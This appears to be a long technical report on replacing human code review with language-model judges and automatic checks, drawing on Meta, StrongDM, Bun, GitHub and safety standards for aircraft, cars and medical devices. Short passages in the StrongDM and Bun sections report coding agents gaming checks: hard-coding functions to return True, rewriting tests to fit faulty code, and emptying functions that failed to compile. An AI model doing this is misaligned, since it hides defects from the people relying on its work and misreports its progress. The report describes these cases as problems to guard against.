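The guarantee is also an average over all the cases the judge decides. If 1% of changes are defective, a judge that accepts everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time and meets a 95% target. A team that wants to merge accepted changes without review should instead limit the share of those changes that are defective, and set that limit well below the project's usual defect rate. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of accepted changes are defective, people would have to check about 3,000 of them and find no defects.

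Later methods are designed to leave fewer cases undecided. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), an uncertain judge searches the web and tries again before abstaining. For code, the natural equivalent of the web search would be to run a test. The method limits the share of wrong verdicts among those the judge gives. On one set of trivia questions, with a limit of 20%, a small model decided about 45% of the cases without searching. The proof covers thresholds fixed in advance, but the software picks the best pair of thresholds out of many, so the paper also reports a stricter version that corrects for this selection. *SCOPE* (2026) offers similar guarantees for choosing the better of two answers.

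No choice of threshold can make up for a judge that is wrong too often. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of cases that any such method must leave undecided. If a model is wrong on a share μ of all cases and the team will tolerate a share α among those it decides, the minimum is

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

Claude Opus 4.8 was wrong on about 30% of the SWE-bench-Live patches when it could only read the code. To reduce the error rate to 5% on the patches it still judged alone, a team would have to escalate at least (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 26%, of the patches to human reviewers. That would be enough only if the model were least confident about exactly the patches it got wrong, so in practice the share would probably be higher.

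### Auditing accepted changes

If people review only rejected and uncertain cases, they never see the changes that the judge wrongly accepts. A team therefore needs to keep checking a random sample of accepted changes.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe what can happen without such checks. Their company runs an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, with an automatic gate meant to flag bad conversations. The gate flagged none of the 100 test conversations in one batch, but people who read all 100 confirmed 23 different defects. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't recover the true rate of bad conversations when the gate flags none.

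This happened partly because the gate mistakenly wasn't connected to the model judge's notes or scores and reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. The judge also had no category for problems such as a wrong shopping cart or an ignored confirmation, so it filed nearly all of them under "brand voice". An audit of accepted cases can expose such a mistake even if the judge works well.

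The audit sample has to be large enough to show whether the judge is missing defects. Suppose a team has 1,000 changes a month, of which 10 are defective, and audits 5% of the roughly 950 that the judge accepts. People would review those 48 changes plus the 47 that the judge flags, or about 95 a month instead of 1,000. But one month of audits with no defects would be weak evidence that the judge is catching them, because a sample of 48 would contain no defects about 60% of the time even if the judge accepted everything. After six months of audits with no defects, the team could say that at most about 1% of accepted changes are defective, which is no better than the project's overall defect rate.

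Audits are therefore good for revealing a judge that fails badly, but take a long time to confirm a low miss rate. A team can get an answer sooner by also sending known past bugs through the whole system, including the gate, and checking that they are stopped. These test cases must not reach the real product, and the judge should be unable to recognise them.

Auditors also miss defects. If they notice only half of them, 300 audits that find no defects put the upper limit on the defect rate at about 2% instead of 1%. Like other reviewers, auditors should judge each change before they see the model's verdict. A team should probably audit risky code more heavily, but it then has to weight the results to correct for this when it estimates the overall defect rate.

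### Measuring again after a change

A judge's error rates depend on the model, the prompt and the kind of code, so a team should measure them again when any of these changes. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected about five times as many of Farrag's correct programs as Claude Opus 5.5 did, even though the two models are from the same family. Error rates can also change when a different agent writes the code, as Fiedler's results suggest, or when the judge is moved to a different project.

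Guarantees can fail in the same way. Jung and colleagues' method still met its targets when calibrated on some chatbots' answers and used on others'. Kotte moved thresholds between datasets that differed more, on tasks such as answering questions and finding names in text, and the thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold automatically during use didn't help. A monitor that kept comparing the output with the right answers correctly certified none of the 16 transfers, but it needed the right answer for every output.

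In a running project, a rise or fall in the number of alarms is a useful warning, but it can have more than one cause. If the judge used to reject 5% of code changes and now rejects 8%, the code may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter, and people have to check a sample of the alarms to find out which. A fall in alarms could mean better code or more missed bugs, so it calls for extra audits of accepted changes.

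The team can keep its labelled examples and run the old and new versions of the judge on all of them, so that people need to look only at the verdicts that differ. Some will differ by chance, and running the old version twice shows how many to expect. When Farrag's models answered 3,341 requests twice, 88 of the verdicts (2.6%) changed. If someone has used the examples to improve the prompt, the team also needs new examples, because the new prompt may do well only on the old ones.

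## Organisations that have reduced human review

A few organisations have handed part of their reviewing to models and have publicly described how they did it, including which tasks people stopped doing and what replaced them. They rarely report the share of defects that got through, which is the figure a team would most want.

### Tests that are meant to fail

At Meta, Becker and colleagues generate tests that pass on the old version of the code and fail on a proposed change. The test and the change can't both be merged, so either someone discards the test or the developer corrects the change.

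Finding one useful test may mean generating many, which is expensive, so the system concentrates on risky changes. A targeting tool trained on past changes flags the riskiest of the previous day's submissions, and the system tests them overnight with spare computing capacity. The better of its two methods works from the developer's intention:

1. A language model infers what the developer was trying to do from the code, the title and the summary of the change.
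2. The model describes how an attempt to do this could go wrong.
3. The system turns these risks into mutants of the old code.
4. For each mutant, it generates a test that passes on the old code and fails on the mutant.
5. It runs the test on the proposed change. If the test fails there too, it becomes a candidate.

Suppose a developer submits a faster version of `isLeapYear` that should give the same answers as before. The new version might lose the 400-year rule, so the system creates the mutant `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0` and the test `assert isLeapYear(2000) == True`. If the developer's version also returns False for 2000, the test fails on it and becomes a candidate.

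The other method, called "dodgy diff", ignores the intention. It treats the proposed change as a mutant and looks for any test that tells it apart from the old code. The team compared both methods with tests from its existing tools:

| Method | Tests | Candidates | Share of changes with a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tests left over from ACH | 13,001 | 29 (0.2%) | not given |
| TestGen-LLM | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) | 3.6% |
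| TestGen-LLM, only tests that add coverage | 1,440 | 14 (0.9%) | not given |
| ACH | 754 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 4.0% |
| Inferred intention | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 7.9% |

These add up to the 22,126 tests reported in the paper's abstract, but only 2,432 came from the two methods designed to catch bugs. More than half came from the leftovers in the first row, which the team has stopped collecting. Becker and colleagues report that the two new methods produce about four times as many candidates per test as the existing tools. This fourfold difference holds against ACH, and against TestGen-LLM when its tests must add coverage. Without that requirement, TestGen-LLM did almost as well as dodgy diff, so most of the improvement came from inferring the intention.

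A candidate shows only that behaviour has changed, so someone still has to work out whether the developer wanted the change.

### Sorting bugs from bad tests

Three automatic assessors score each candidate from −1 (very probably a false alarm) to 1 (very probably a real bug). Two of them use models, which receive the test, the record of its run, the code change and the inferred intention:

- Llama 3.3 70B answers yes or no to whether the failure is unexpected. The score depends on how probable the model considered its answer, so a confident yes is close to 1 and a confident no is close to −1.
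- A panel that includes Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 rates the likelihood of a bug as high (1), medium (0) or low (−1). The median is the score.

The third assessor applies fixed rules, which engineers wrote after sorting candidates by hand. These are some of them:

| What the rule looks for | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The software that runs the tests failed | False alarm |
| The test requires a function to make particular internal calls | False alarm |
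| The test set up a stand-in for another component incorrectly | False alarm |
| A value changed from True to False, and the code that defines it did not change | Possible bug |
| Behaviour changed although the developer meant only to refactor | Possible bug |
| Behaviour changed although the developer meant only to delete unused code | Possible bug |

The rules also favour candidates that an engineer could dismiss quickly. An engineer can easily tell whether a value should have changed from True to False. Working out whether some elements of a large data structure should have changed order can take ten times as long or more, so Becker and colleagues would accept about ten times as many false alarms if they were easy to check.

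Engineers on the testing team look at the scores and decide which candidates to raise with the developer. They send a short message that describes the change in behaviour and asks whether it was intended. In the leap-year example, the message could say that `isLeapYear(2000)` used to return True and now returns False. The developer has to read the test only if the change was unintended. The developer judges one concrete case instead of reading an assertion, as with the questions in Fakhoury's TiCoder study, and has just written the change, so remembers what it was meant to do.

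### Eight bugs among 41 reports

The team sent 41 of these messages between mid-September and the end of October 2025, and eight identified real bugs. A detailed analysis found that four of the bugs would have caused severe failures. In two of the other cases, engineers added protective code, and in the remaining two, developers abandoned the change.

Eight of the 41 reports (19.5%) were true positives, but with so few reports the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 34%. Even the low end might be good enough. If each of the 33 false alarms took five minutes to dismiss, developers spent less than three hours on them, which is very little time for preventing four severe failures. This estimate excludes computing costs and the time the testing team spent choosing what to report.

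The claim that models cut human review by about 70% is based on 600 candidates that engineers also examined by hand. Of the candidates with model scores low enough to be discarded, more than 98% were false alarms. Becker and colleagues say in a footnote that this precision is to be expected because almost all the candidates were false alarms, so a judge that discarded everything could have achieved it too.

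In the footnote, the team says that the 70% saving is the result that matters and that it believes it lost no real bugs. The paper doesn't report a count that would confirm this, though the team may be right. With a precision just above 98%, up to eight of the about 420 discarded candidates (70% of 600) could be real bugs, the same number the team confirmed in its reports. The hand-sorting was also informal, since its purpose was to find patterns for the rules.

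Another team would have to choose its own cut-off for discarding candidates. One of the cut-offs Meta used, according to the paper, was a panel score of 0, which means a medium rather than low likelihood of a bug. Cutting the work by 70% lets the same people handle 3.3 times as many candidates, though the paper rounds this up to about four.

As mentioned earlier, scores differed between the changes that reviewers accepted and those they refused. This is some independent evidence that the assessors can recognise bugs, but the difference was clearer with dodgy diff than with inferred intention, the method that found more candidates. Five of six comparisons were statistically significant with dodgy diff, and only one of six with inferred intention.

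The rules and the models also agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance. Becker and colleagues think the rules and models detect different things, because noise alone would be unlikely to produce the observed differences. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how many bugs all three would miss.

The 70% figure also covers only the sorting of test failures, not code review. Nobody at Meta had to sort these candidates before the new system produced them, so the models made an additional check practical. The study does not count bugs in changes that the targeting tool ignored or that produced no candidate. Any real bug that an engineer mistook for an intended change would also have been counted as a false alarm.

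People still decided which candidates to report, but the team hopes eventually to send high-scoring ones automatically. A false alarm does little harm here, so removing human review from this step seems much safer than removing it from the decision to merge.

In the month to 11 December 2025, the system also generated 7,987 tests that passed on the proposed change. The team suggests keeping such tests as regression tests, though someone would still have to confirm their expected values.

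### StrongDM's software factory

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how StrongDM's AI team builds software. People write specifications, and agents do everything else until the software works. The team's rules forbid people to write or review code. McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, founded the team with two colleagues in July 2025. They were building software that helps manage user permissions across several connected services.

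Tests alone did not work. Agents passed narrow ones with shortcuts such as a function that always returns True, and an agent that can edit a test can rewrite it to match faulty code. The team therefore switched to scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. It often keeps the scenarios outside the codebase as a held-out check.

In a typical scenario, a new employee might join the finance department and need access to its spreadsheets. Simulated users play through it many times, and a model judges what happened. StrongDM uses the term "satisfaction" for the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. McCarthy prefers this to a simple pass or fail because much of the software contains AI agents, so it can behave differently each time.

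The share of runs that satisfy the user doesn't measure how serious the failures are. If 97 of 100 runs satisfy the user, the other three could be slow responses or cases where a new employee gained access to everyone's salaries. A team that builds security software would have to count these two kinds of failure separately.

The score also depends on the judge's errors. If the judge rejects 5% of good runs and accepts 20% of bad ones, software that really satisfies users 97% of the time scores about 93%, and software that satisfies them 90% of the time scores about 88%, so a difference of seven percentage points shrinks to about five. The previous section's correction for a judge's errors applies here, but McCarthy doesn't give the error rates for StrongDM's judge needed to use it.

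### Cloned services

Software that manages permissions has to work with other companies' products, so StrongDM built imitations of six of them: Okta (which handles logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the imitations without hitting usage limits or causing damage, and can test failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

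Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that the team gave coding agents a service's public documentation and had them build an imitation of the service from it. Jay Taylor, who created the clones, added that the aim was full compatibility with the most popular software libraries that customers use to connect to each service.

That is a sensible check, because other people wrote those libraries. But a library can work with a clone that behaves wrongly in rare cases. If the real Okta cancels a former employee's access immediately and the clone takes an hour, StrongDM's software could pass every scenario and still mishandle the real service. Agents that misread the documentation could make the same mistake in the clone and the product. Running a sample of harmless scenarios on the real services would expose some of these differences.

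Willison, a software developer, visited the team in October 2025, three months after it formed. By then it had working clones and many simulated users. He was impressed, and compared the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, an expensive but very effective way to check software. He also found it remarkable that anyone would build security software from unreviewed model-written code.

The main objection was the cost. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, or about $20,000 a month. At that price, Willison finds the method far less interesting, because a company would need very profitable products to pay for it.

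More fundamentally, neither account reports how many defects reached users, how many scenarios each release had to pass or how serious the failures were. StrongDM has published one of its programs, which has more than 30,000 lines of code, so outsiders can at least examine that one. Its experience shows that a small team can build working software this way, but judging how safe that software is would require defect rates.

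People at StrongDM stopped reading code, but someone still had to decide what the software should do and whether the scenarios covered it. Of a reviewer's three jobs, StrongDM automated the decision to merge and made the work on expected behaviour more important.

### Bun's million new lines

The port of Bun to Rust had a much stronger oracle than StrongDM's scenarios, because Bun's existing tests didn't depend on the old language. Sumner merged the port 11 days after starting, with more than a million lines added. A reviewer would have had to read more than 90,000 lines a day to cover them all in that time.

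At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, in groups with separate tasks. One copy wrote the code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the code change but not the author's reasoning. Before the main run, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the results into a guide. A trial on three of the 1,448 files followed.

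The agents took shortcuts here too. When the task was to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner changed the instructions instead of fixing lines by hand, so that reviewers rejected any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. The problem stopped within a few hours.

What Sumner read himself was a selection:

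- the translation guide and a list of how long each piece of data should stay in memory;
- the agents' output, for signs that something was going wrong;
- the model reviewers' work, to see whether they caught differences between the old and new code;
- a lot of the new code, side by side with the old.

Sumner merged the port once the whole test suite passed on all six platforms. On one version of Linux, the suite had about 60,000 tests containing 1.4 million checks. No tests had been skipped or deleted, and Sumner confirmed by hand that they were running, which is worth doing given the empty checks in Farrag's study.

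The tests sometimes failed on correct code. One required Bun to report an error on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, because the old version ran out of memory for nested calls. The new version used less of this memory and read the file without an error, so the test failed.

### The defects that appeared later

By July 8, eight weeks after the merge, the team knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. Sumner describes four:

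| What went wrong | When it happened |
|---|---|
| Some pages stopped updating correctly while a developer edited them | In release builds, on certain projects that use React |
| Bun crashed where it used to ignore a stray byte | On text in one encoding with an odd number of bytes |
| Bun could store only 270,272 file names, down from 8.4 million | In very large projects |
| A stray letter "r" appeared after package names | When the name was printed as a link |

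Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. The first fault in the table is an example, and Python has a similar trap:

```python
assert add_file(graph, "page.js") == 3
```

This line adds a file and checks the result. With the `-O` option, Python removes all assertions, so the file is never added. Rust removes the corresponding kind of check from the version that users receive, whereas the function in the Zig code always ran. The new line looked like a faithful translation and worked in the developers' own builds.

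This is a weakness of using old tests for a new implementation. People write tests for mistakes they expect, and nobody working in Zig had much reason to test whether the code inside that check would run. Comparing the old and new programs on generated inputs might have caught the crash on odd-length text, but probably not the stray letter, which appeared only in one interactive command.

Nineteen known faults is a good result for such a large change, but the miss rate is unknown because nobody knows how many faults remain. When Sumner published the count, the Rust version was available only as a preview, but people were already using it through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which had included it since June 17. Willison found the unreleased version number in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the switch. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun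 and makes Claude, so this account comes from an interested party, though it is unusually open about mistakes.

After the merge, Claude carried out 11 rounds of security review, and the team set up software that feeds generated input to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. This testing had led to about 15 proposed fixes after 100 billion runs. Claude writes these fixes and people review them. The preview also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version, which users deciding whether to switch would have to weigh against the regressions.

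### Replacing a program in pieces

GitHub took a more gradual approach when it moved the software that runs its Copilot agent to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) reports that one developer did most of the work in a few months, a job that would once have taken a team a year or two. Coding agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines of Rust, at a cost of roughly $120,000.

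According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub combined automated testing with human review and used an interface that let the Rust code work alongside the existing program. Downie (2026) notes in *Making the migration affordable* that the new code arrived in 128 pull requests, each replacing part of the old version. The team kept releasing the product throughout, so a fault could show up while most of the old code was still in place.

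GitHub kept human approval but reduced how much of the code people read. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says that teammates reviewed the work but that no person read all 800,000 lines. If those lines were spread evenly, each pull request would contain more than 6,000. A reviewer can check the structure, the tests and the risky parts of a change that size, but is unlikely to examine every line closely.

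Existing tests are a weaker oracle for a live service, because its customers may rely on behaviour that nobody tested. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes this problem in the service that connects customers and Anthropic's own apps to Claude. Claude wrote a first Rust version of the central part in about a week. Showing that it behaved like the old one was harder, so the team used the running Python service as the reference, and groups of Claude agents found and fixed differences between the two versions. This method catches differences that a test suite would miss, provided that the comparison includes requests that trigger them.

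Checking the new version against the old one may not suit every rewrite. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists others from recent months, including Shopify's mobile apps and X's website. If a company redesigns an app while rewriting it, developers can still use the old version to check that a payment reaches the right account, but not to check whether a new screen is correct.

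### Keeping a person at the end

Some organisations automate much of the checking but still have a person approve the result. Uber's AutoClean removes old feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. Once a feature is permanently on, its flag and the code for the "off" case are no longer needed. InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026) reports that AutoClean has removed more than 16,000 flags and over a million lines of code.

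Uber's AutoClean removes unused branches of code, using AI agents and a tool that makes fixed kinds of edits. It repairs changes that fail the automatic tests, and a separate system called CodeCourt checks the changes. The team that owns the code then reviews each one. Uber kept this human review even though the work has a fairly clear oracle, since removing an unused branch shouldn't change what the program does. The owners may know something the code doesn't show, such as a plan to turn a feature off again next month.

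Microsoft also kept people in charge of .NET, its software development platform. Over ten months, GitHub's coding agent opened 878 pull requests in the main .NET runtime repository, and the team merged 535 (61%). The other 343 were still open or had been closed without merging. Developers may reject a change because it is unnecessary or no longer wanted, so these weren't all defective. A team that dropped human review would need to be confident that its automatic checks could make the same decisions, including rejecting code that works but isn't wanted.

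## Rules and responsibility when a tool replaces a reviewer

Uber and Microsoft can decide whether to keep a person at the end of the process. Companies that make aircraft, cars, medical devices or drugs have less freedom, because they have to justify their safety checks to others. Most of the rules they follow are older than language models, but one principle also applies to model judges: if nobody checks a tool's output, there must be separate evidence that the tool is reliable.

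### Aircraft software

DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft, and DO-330 is its companion on tools. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts them as one way to meet its safety rules, according to its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). They aren't mandatory, but a company that chooses to use them must follow them fully.

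*Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a group of the standards' users, explains when a tool needs "qualification". Qualification means evidence that engineers can rely on the tool for a particular aircraft system. A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. A compiler normally doesn't, because engineers test the program it produces.

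The amount of evidence depends on what the tool could do wrong and on how critical the aircraft software is, with level A the most critical. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification* gives the levels:

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its result justifies dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
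| Only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose a landing-gear warning must sound within one second, and a test log shows that it took 1.4 seconds. A model that approves this log misses an error but can't insert one, so it falls under TQL-5, which has 14 objectives compared with 76 for TQL-1. The team must define what the tool has to do, show that the tool does this in the team's own environment, and analyse the tool's known problems. The team doesn't need to know how the supplier built the tool, so a commercial model could in principle qualify.

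The requirements are stricter if the team also stops reviewing code because the model has approved the test results. For software at level A or B, the model would need TQL-4. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that TQL-4 requires a description of everything the tool does and some detail about its architecture. It is hard to see how anyone could write such a description for a general-purpose language model.

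Pothon also describes a fallback in which the team qualifies the tool at TQL-5 and takes credit only for the check that the tool performs, so people keep reviewing the code. If the records later show that part of this review never finds an error, the team can use those records to argue for dropping that part. A team outside aviation could do the same by running a model judge alongside its reviewers for a while, but the argument holds only if those reviewers also catch known bugs.

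### Cars

ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, takes more account of the process around a tool. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, in *ISO 26262*, explain the two ratings in its 2011 edition:

- **Tool impact** is TI1 if an error in the tool could not put a fault into the product or leave one undetected. Otherwise, or if nobody can tell, it is TI2.
- **Error detection** is TD1 if the process is very likely to prevent or catch the tool's errors, TD2 if the likelihood is medium, and TD3 in all other cases.

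A tool's impact and its detection rating together determine its tool confidence level (TCL). A tool with no impact is at TCL1 and needs no qualification. A tool with an impact is at TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3 for a detection rating of TD1, TD2 or TD3 respectively. Tools at TCL2 or TCL3 need qualification. Siemens describes the same levels in the 2018 edition.

A model that approves test results has an impact, because a wrong approval can leave a fault in the car. The model is at TCL3 if nothing later would catch the mistake, and at TCL1 if a separate test of the same requirement would almost certainly catch it.

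Extra checks can therefore be cheaper than qualification. Slotosch and colleagues analysed 37 tools that one company used to develop car software, and 11 would have needed qualification. After the company added checks, such as having someone inspect a log of the compiler's settings, only one still needed it. Under aviation's classification, checks elsewhere in the process don't automatically lower a tool's qualification level, though Pothon notes that a company can discuss a lower level with the authorities.

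For the tools that still need qualification, *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) lists four routes: develop the tool to a safety standard, validate it, evaluate how its supplier developed it, or build up confidence through use. A team that rents a model from an AI company controls only the validation and its own use of the model. According to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), the supplier can provide documents and test reports, but the tool's user is fully responsible for qualifying it for each application.

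Teams can avoid much of this work by not letting the model approve anything. In *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (2026), ordinary software checks sensor recordings against the safety requirements. A language model receives only the recordings that violate a requirement and suggests where the fault is. A wrong suggestion can waste an engineer's time, but it can't turn a failure into a pass unless someone uses it to dismiss the violation. In the landing-gear example, ordinary software could also compare 1.4 seconds with the one-second limit, and would be much easier to qualify than a language model.

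### Varying answers and new versions

Qualifying a tool is harder when it can give different verdicts on the same input. When Farrag's models judged the same material twice, about 2.6% of verdicts changed. A judge that catches a defect nine times out of ten will usually pass a trial that includes the defect once. If an agent can then submit the same faulty code three times, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 27%. A trial should therefore repeat each case, and the pipeline should limit attempts.

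A model judge also can't realistically meet a fixed rule such as "reject every log that violates a requirement", since one wrong approval breaks it. The team would have to state a tolerable error rate and persuade the authority to accept it. A reasonable benchmark, from Pothon, is that a tool should be at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces.

Under DO-330, a team can reuse a tool's existing qualification as it stands only if the tool's version, requirements and operating environment are unchanged. If the tool changes, the team has to analyse the effects and repeat any checks the analysis shows are needed. With a conventional tool, a list of changes may show that most functions are unaffected. An AI company may publish no such list, and even slight retraining could affect any of a model's verdicts, so the safe course is to repeat the whole trial.

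A team can keep the model version fixed by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. If it uses a supplier's model, it should at least request a dated version and block automatic upgrades. It then needs time to test a replacement before the supplier retires that version. Both arrangements keep the test results relevant for longer, though they don't make the judge more accurate.

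### When a human check counts

In aviation, a team doesn't have to qualify a tool if someone independently verifies its output. For a tool that could miss errors, that verification includes confirming the activity the tool automates. If a model approves 500 test logs, a person who only reads and signs its summary has not confirmed that the logs meet the requirements. The person would have to check every log, so the model would save little work. Auditing 25 logs would leave the other 475 verdicts unverified.

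Under ISO 26262, the value of a human check depends on how likely it is to catch the tool's mistakes. The programmers in Kaufman's study recognised about half of the wrong assertions, so a team that claims its reviewers are very likely to catch mistakes should have evidence that they do better.

A second tool can replace the person if it doesn't share the first tool's errors. Pothon mentions separate development teams and different technical approaches as ways to achieve this, and warns about components that both tools use. Two language models that fail on the same cases would not meet this condition, even if they came from different companies.

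### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration issued its final guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*, on 3 February 2026. It covers software that medical device companies use in production and quality management, including AI tools. It doesn't cover the software in the device, so a team that wants a model to approve tests of a pacemaker's software can't rely on it. The guidance is not binding, but companies are still legally required to validate their production and quality software.

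FDA treats software as high risk if its failure could foreseeably lead to a quality problem that compromises safety. One example is software that decides, with little or no human review, whether a product is acceptable. A human check can lower the risk. In one example in the guidance, software orders and delivers manufacturing materials, and a qualified person checks them before use. FDA rates this as an intermediate risk because the person should reject the wrong materials. In another, the software also does the checking, and FDA rates the risk as high.

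Testing tools often count as lower-risk supporting software. The guidance gives a low rating to a tool that automates user-interface tests, because its failure would only disrupt or delay updates. But if a model judge wrongly approved an update to the program that controls a steriliser's temperature, the factory might ship devices that were not sterile. A company therefore shouldn't give its model the low rating just because it is a testing tool.

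The FDA sets no maximum error rate. For high-risk software, it suggests more rigorous testing, such as written test cases with expected results. A company can test less rigorously if later inspections would catch the software's mistakes.

### Drug manufacturing

US drug rules already require human approval of some documents that AI can write. On 2 April 2026, FDA sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a small manufacturer in Michigan. According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), the company had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and production records. When investigators asked about legal requirements the company had not met, staff replied that the AI had not told them about those requirements.

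FDA answered in its letter that an authorised member of the company's quality unit must review and approve what the AI produces. DLA Piper describes the letter as the first to cite a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) did not take it as a sign that FDA opposes AI. The case concerned documents, not test verdicts, but it shows that a company can't excuse a violation by blaming its AI agent.

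PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, released for consultation in July 2025, goes further and would add AI to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice. It says companies should not use language models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other uses, qualified staff would be responsible for making sure the output is suitable.

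For the AI models it does allow in critical applications, the draft contains several rules that would suit any team with a model judge:

- The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to know how well that process performs.
- The people who develop the model must not have had access to the test data.
- The company should consider having the model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low.
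- After any change to the model or the process around it, the company must consider a new test and justify any decision not to run one.
- If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it must monitor that person's performance.

The draft excludes models that might give different outputs for identical inputs. Repeatability is useful in an investigation, but a repeatable model can still be inaccurate, for example by approving the same faulty batch every time.

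The draft's exclusion of language models may not remain in the final version. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reported in its notes of a February meeting that the draft had drawn about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* says the consultation suggested support for allowing language models, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing the ban. As of June, publication was planned for early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026).

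Drapeau (2026) argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that lifting the ban would change little. A company can't prove that its test cases were absent from a language model's training data if it doesn't know what that data was. A model's explanation may also be a justification it produced after reaching its verdict. New, private test cases would make the first problem easier to solve, but the second would remain.

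The EU's AI Act separately requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, effectively while they are in use. If a team is testing such a system, its tests have to cover the oversight features. Using a model to check the tests of an ordinary accounting program doesn't make that program a high-risk system.

### Liability when nobody read the code

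No regulator asks for this kind of evidence before most software is released. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* considers who might be liable if security software from StrongDM, whose team doesn't read its code, failed because of an error that no person had seen. The essay names the engineers who designed the process, the AI company whose model wrote the code, and the company that sold the product.

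One answer is that responsibility belongs to whoever designed the process and chose to release its output, because they decided what the specification required, which model would judge the results and how many failures to tolerate. Safety standards work similarly when they make a tool's user responsible for qualifying it. The argument is persuasive about who should answer for a failure, but a court could divide legal liability differently.

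The Stanford essay objects that a fault would be hard to trace. If a former employee kept access to confidential files, the cause could be in the code, the test that passed it, the imitation service that the test ran on, or the specification. No person at StrongDM read the code, wrote the test or built the service. The essay warns that engineers who have stopped reading code may also lose the skills to find the cause.

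However, engineers can still go back and read code that nobody read at first. Bun's team found and fixed 19 regressions in a port too large for anyone to have reviewed fully before the merge. They could compare the port with the old program, which isn't possible with a new product. Tracing may therefore be possible, though slow and laborious, and the loss of skill is so far a prediction.

The essay's claim that existing law assumes someone looked at the work is too broad, because some liability doesn't depend on how carefully anyone worked. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for certain kinds of harm from a defect without proof of negligence. The directive is due to apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. If a claim depends on negligence or a contract, what the company checked may matter a great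 deal. The essay cites no court case that settles the question for unread code.

Customers face a more immediate problem. If they ask how StrongDM tested a product, an honest answer is that agents tested it against imitation services and the score exceeded a threshold. According to the essay, no industry standard defines a sufficient score. Vendors' contracts still use the same disclaimers as when people reviewed the code. A vendor could offer a warranty based on the scenarios it had tested, but the essay says nobody has done so, partly because insurers cannot price the risk.

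### Records of a verdict

Tracing a fault is much easier if the team saved the basis for each verdict. FDA recommends that a company's record of its software checks include the intended use, the risk analysis, the tests, any problems, the conclusion, and who did the work and when. It prefers system logs to screenshots and paper copies. For a model judge, the record of one verdict on `isLeapYear` could look like this:

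| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Code | The exact version of `isLeapYear` that the model judged |
| Source of the verdict | The calendar rule in version 3 of the requirements |
| Model | Its name and dated version, the prompt and the settings |
| Inputs | The requirement, the code change and the full test log |
| Result | "Accept", with the complete answer and any confidence score |
| Earlier attempts | One rejection, after which the agent changed the code |
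| Approver | Merged automatically under a rule that the head of payments approved on 3 November |

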